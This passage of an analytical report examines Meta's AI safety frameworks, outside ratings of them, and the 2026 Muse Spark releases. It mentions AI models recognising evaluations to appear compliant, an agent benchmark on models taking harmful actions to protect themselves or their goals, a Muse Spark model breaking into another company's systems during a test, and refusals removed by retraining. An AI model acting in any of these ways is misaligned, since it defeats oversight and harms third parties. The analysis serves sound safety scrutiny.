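Meta came fourth, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and G42. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Meta had the highest score of any company for risk modelling, because it published concrete threat scenarios. It also had the highest score for its plans to look for new risks after release. It did worst on governance, scoring 0% for having a senior risk officer, for board oversight and for protecting staff who raise concerns.

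The authors took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they caution that low scores may be natural in such a young field. These reasons explain only part of Meta's shortfall, because a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, more than twice Meta's total.

Small differences in rank mean little, because the scores depend on how the researchers classified each passage. For example, they gave Meta 0% for having an internal process to identify unknown risks before release, but credited its threat-modelling workshops under monitoring after release. Meta also planned to look for novel risks in advance if it expected a model to go well beyond the frontier. A score of 50% on that criterion would have added nearly two points to Meta's total, more than its lead over Google DeepMind, which came fifth.

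The study is also limited because the researchers assessed whether a company had described a process, not whether the process was any good or whether the company followed it. No change in scoring could remove this limit. A company could score well for a clear threshold that it had set far too high. xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card.

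The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, grades companies on both their conduct and their policies. For its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, six experts used public evidence and a company survey to assess seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas. They graded against fixed standards but decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then weighted the six areas equally. For the *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition*, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators. The grades for 2024 come from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*.

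| Edition | Meta's overall grade | Score | Rank | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | F | 0.65 | 6th of 6 | F |
| Summer 2025 | D | 1.06 | 5th of 7 | D+ |
| Winter 2025 | D | 1.10 | 6th of 8 | D+ |

Publishing the framework probably accounts for much of the rise from F to D+ in the last column. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute credited Meta with "clear thresholds and risk modeling mechanisms". This is compatible with the Center for AI Policy's complaint about ambiguity if the two judgements concern different things. Meta was clear about what it would do at each level, but not about how it would decide which level a model had reached.

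The overall grade is a poor measure of the framework, which falls under only one of the six areas. The others include user privacy, whistleblowing and plans for controlling AI that surpasses humans, for which Meta received an F. Meta was also one of three companies that did not answer the winter survey.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the differences between their ranking and others to their focus on written commitments, but that focus cannot fully explain them. On safety frameworks alone, the winter index gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+, although the institute divided that area into the same four dimensions as SaferAI. The experts therefore disagreed about the quality of the policies as well as about how much else to count.

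The institute also advised Meta to take "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights". The 2025 framework did not require this, because it allowed Meta to publish any model that Meta rated as moderate risk.

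## What did Meta change in 2026, and which models has it released under the new rules?

Meta replaced the 2025 framework on 7 April 2026 with a longer document, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. A day later it launched Muse Spark, its first major model since Llama 4, without releasing the weights. By mid-October it had renamed its rules again and published the weights of a later Muse Spark model, although it had rated earlier models in the family as high risk before safeguards were applied.

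### The new thresholds

Meta has replaced "uniquely enable" and "significant uplift" with "substantially contribute" as the main test for both upper risk levels. The new test, which Meta defines as being "a material factor" in the outcome, is easier to meet. A model that could run a whole scam operation can now count as high risk even if a competitor's model could do the same.

Under the old test, which Meta kept, a model is critical if it would uniquely enable a scenario in a deployment where Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Under a new test, a model is also critical if it could substantially contribute to a scenario while Meta is still developing it, for instance because someone steals the weights.

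Meta softened the wording of its prescribed responses, changing "Stop" to "Develop with mitigations" and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The practical difference is smaller than the labels suggest. The 2025 framework also let Meta release a high-risk model after reducing its risk to moderate. For a critical model, Meta says the necessary security is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", so work would in effect pause until the safeguards were ready.

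The more important change is that the levels now describe a model before mitigation. A high rating used to mean that the model stayed inside the company. Meta can now offer a model with that rating to the public if it judges the residual risk to be moderate or lower, so much more depends on whether the safeguards work.

| Subject | 2025 | April 2026 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Uniquely enable, or give significant uplift | Substantially contribute | Tighter |
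| Critical risk | Stop development | Develop with mitigations | Looser wording, similar in practice |
| High risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations | Looser wording, similar in practice |
| Staff access to dangerous models | A few experts or a core research team | "Heightened access controls" | Looser |
| Corporate break-in | Fully automated, against first-rate defences | Substantial help, against typical defences | Mostly tighter |
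| Models covered | Those that exceed the most advanced models | Those likely to be more capable in a risk domain, or trained with at least 10^26 operations | Tighter |
| Risks covered | Cyber, chemical and biological | Loss of control added | Tighter |
| Publication | No promise to publish ratings | A preparedness report for each frontier release | Tighter |

The break-in scenario is mostly tighter, but the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta also dropped the rule that let it move a model out of the critical level by identifying another obstacle to the catastrophe, though it may still remove outcomes that no longer meet its criteria.

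Meta is less consistent about what it compares a model with. In the cybersecurity scenarios, it asks whether an attack would be much cheaper or faster than it would be "absent Frontier AI capabilities", so Meta can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one. But the glossary still allows the control group in an uplift study to use existing AI models, so the baseline in those studies still rises as AI models improve, as it did in 2025.

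### Two numerical tests

Meta avoided numbers in 2025 but now gives several, including a threshold for a screening test of hacking ability. Testers set the model "capture the flag" puzzles, in which it has to find a hidden piece of text by, for example, breaking into a single weakly defended machine. They score it by pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds. If the model scores below 75% in every category of puzzle, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower. Otherwise, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and holds back deployment until testers have tried harder tasks.

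Allowing ten attempts makes the screen sensitive. A model with probability p of solving a puzzle in one attempt has probability 1 − (1 − p)^10 of solving it at least once in ten, which reaches 75% when p is only about 13%. Code World Model solved a quarter of a similar set of puzzles in 2025 with ten attempts at each, so it would have stayed well below the 75% threshold.

The threshold for the next stage, high risk, is much higher. Meta's examples are a model that takes over a corporate-scale network without triggering standard alarms, and one that produces a working attack on a critical flaw in popular software.

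For biological weapons, Meta measures a model's safeguards with BioTIER, a set of requests for information that could help someone develop such a weapon. To release a model above moderate risk, Meta requires it to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time "against all adversarial attacks" in a typical collection. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models.

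The first figure is low, since a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to one direct request in five. The second could mean either that 40% of answers must be safe under each type of attack, or that 40% of requests must get safe answers whichever attack someone tries, which would be considerably harder.

Neither figure measures what a model could do after someone trained it not to refuse. For open-weight models, Meta therefore says it will consider attackers who can continue the training, and will train the models in the dangerous subjects to estimate their maximum capability. This corrects the most serious omission in the Code World Model tests.

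### Loss of control

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. It tests for the failure of two controls, the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it afterwards, and does not try to list every harm that might follow from a loss of control.

Testers first check for basic skills, such as completing software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, or carrying out a side task without doing noticeably worse at the main one. If a model has any of these skills, they run harder tests to see whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, or recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour to look compliant.

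Meta also gives example limits for models that have these basic skills. They must score at least 40% on MASK, which tests honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which tests whether a model working as an agent will take harmful actions to protect itself or its goals. The second limit is generous. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives Muse Spark's score as 47.7%, just under the limit Meta had published the day before launching the model.

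### Who decides, and what California's law adds

Meta now gives responsibility to its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk, instead of an unnamed "leadership team". The Chief AI Officer must ensure that the Director has enough staff, money and computing power. Meta also promises internal compliance reviews and protection for employees who report breaches, and says its board oversees regulatory compliance. These changes answer much of the criticism of its governance in 2025, but they do not make the decision independent. Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, also helps to lead Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops the models, according to Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough*.

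The preparedness reports may be the most useful addition. For each frontier release, open or closed, Meta promises to publish the risk rating, test results, mitigations and its reasons for deployment, and to explain any redactions where it safely can. It must update a report promptly if, for example, a closed model becomes an open one. But the original report is due only "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which does not clearly require Meta to publish it before deployment.

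These promises have some legal force under California's SB 53. Meta's April text does not name the law, but its 10^26 figure matches the one California uses to define a frontier model. Meta's plans to give the authorities summaries of the risks of internal use and to protect whistleblowers also resemble duties in the statute. But the law lets Meta choose its own thresholds, and phrases such as "as appropriate" leave the state little to enforce.

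### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published with Muse Spark on 8 April, says the new standards apply equally to models that are open, closed or available through an API. Muse Spark was closed, and Fortune (2026) noted that few people would be able to use it outside Meta's own products, "at least for the moment". Fortune also noted that Meta had inflated Llama 4's benchmark scores by using specialised versions it never released, which is a reason to want outside checks on Meta's safety scores too.

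The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes Meta's launch decision. Meta rated the model without safeguards as high risk in chemistry and biology because it could help people of low or moderate skill obtain known medium-impact weapons and help skilled groups obtain more destructive ones. Under the framework, Meta could deploy the model only after reducing that risk to moderate or lower.

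Meta did this with several layers of protection: the model refuses dangerous requests, and Meta acts against persistent misuse and looks for worrying patterns in users' activity over time. Meta could not do most of this with downloaded copies, so the rating gave it a good safety reason to keep the weights private. Safety may not have been the deciding reason, though, since a closed model also has commercial advantages.

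In June Meta added a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* rated its risk as moderate or lower with the mitigations carried over from Muse Spark, but that rating covers only use within the Meta AI assistant.

Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July and was the first of the family that outside developers could use through a public API. Meta kept the high rating for chemical and biological risk before mitigation, and this time could not rule out a high rating in cybersecurity either. It rated loss of control as moderate or lower, and gave the same rating to the residual risk in the other two domains. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

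| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 49.7 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Hacking puzzles, one attempt (Cybench) | 65.4 | 92.9 | 100.0 |
| Flaws in real software (CyberGym) | 43.5 | 59.0 | 81.8 |
| Complex attack scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 26.0 |
| Safe answers on biological weapons (BioTIER) | 98.0 | 97.7 | 69.2 |
| Harmful actions as an agent (Agentic Misalignment) | 47.7 | 1.1 | 0.0 |

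Muse Spark 1.1 solved almost all the hacking puzzles in a single attempt but almost none of the complex scenarios. Meta could have used the second result to argue for a moderate rating, so it was fairly cautious not to rule out a high one. The model's BioTIER refusal scores are also far above the required 80%, even without Meta's extra filters. But fine-tuning can remove these refusals, and the virology score, more than twice the human expert baseline, suggests how much knowledge the model could then provide.

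In August, a Muse Spark model broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, showing that a model can do damage before any release. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI models, quotes Meta's explanation that Irregular, the outside firm running the test, had accidentally given the model internet access. None of Meta's safeguards for public users would have applied to that test. The April framework lists a "major incident" involving a model as a reason to update its preparedness report.

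### Meta returns to open weights

Zuckerberg had raised the possibility of closed models in July 2025, when he wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would share the benefits of superintelligence widely but would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. By August 2026 his emphasis had shifted to broad distribution. Mion (2026), in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, reported his argument that Meta should distribute such AI broadly because concentrated power threatens individuals. The two positions are compatible, since Meta can distribute AI broadly through an app it controls without open-sourcing the model.

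Meta did publish the weights of one model that same day, 10 August. Muse Glimmer has 30B parameters and is small enough to run on a powerful consumer laptop (SiliconANGLE, *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters*, 2026). Willison welcomed its Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with far fewer restrictions than Llama's. Wang said at the time that Meta was also preparing an open release of Muse Spark 1.2 (Lambert, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, 2026).

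*Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. The article also pointed out that the European AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models, so publishing the weights of such a model would not free Meta from the stricter duties.

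On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's two most capable models, which customers can use only through Meta's own services. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk from the models without safeguards, but judged the risk remaining with safeguards to be moderate or lower in all three domains.

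Three days later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them at a time. Lambert thinks it is very probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. If so, Meta waited ten weeks after launching that model and published the weights only once it had two stronger generations to sell. By contrast, it published the weights of Llama 4 Maverick on the day it announced the model.

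### How could Muse Spark Open pass?

Meta assessed the open model under another set of rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta still applied the April version to Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, so it must have switched between then and 15 October. The Muse Wonder assessment, from the same week, uses the April version's three risk domains and its "moderate or lower" rating, which suggests that the new framework kept much of the earlier structure.

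Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports the result in one sentence: the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement does not state the thresholds, give a risk level or explain how Meta accounted for retraining. These omissions matter because Meta had rated two earlier Muse Spark models as high risk before mitigation, and publishing the weights removes every mitigation that runs on Meta's servers.

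In the model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta says additional safety training makes the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta also recommends that developers add their own guardrails. These measures help with honest developers and casual misuse, but a determined attacker would leave out the guardrails and try to train away the refusals.

Retraining is a normal use of the model. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced support for two kinds of further training on the day of the release. The expense of retraining a model this large would deter many people, but a single well-funded group could do it and post an altered copy. Meta says the model can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers.

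The extra training apparently reduced the model's general ability only slightly, by about one point on a general index, according to Lambert. Such an index is a poor measure of virology knowledge, but the small loss doesn't suggest that Meta removed much of what the model knew.

Meta might instead have compared the model with others already available, as it did with Code World Model. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, released in July and August. But general rankings do not measure how useful a model is for building a weapon. The comparison would also fit poorly with the April framework's cybersecurity scenarios, whose baseline is a world without frontier AI. Meta may have changed that baseline in the newer framework, or its tests may have shown that the retrained model was less dangerous than its predecessors' ratings imply.

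The best evidence would be a test of the model after hostile retraining. OpenAI published such a test for its open model gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, with access to a web browser, and at hacking puzzles. The retrained model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its high-risk level. This result is reassuring only if OpenAI rated o3 correctly, but outsiders can at least see the reasoning.

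In April, Meta had committed to similar testing. Its October announcement reports no results from retraining, and refers readers to the model card for detailed results and to a full evaluation report that would be "available soon". By then anyone could download the weights, so the report would come too late for Meta to act on any mistake outsiders found in it.

Early reactions to the release focused more on competition than on these tests. Lambert called it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". He objected mainly to the licence, which requires products built on the model to display "Built with Muse", companies with revenue above $20 million a month to get a separate agreement, and every user to accept a list of prohibited uses. He expects many people to ignore these terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models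 are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* had raised the safety concern about open-weight models in general.
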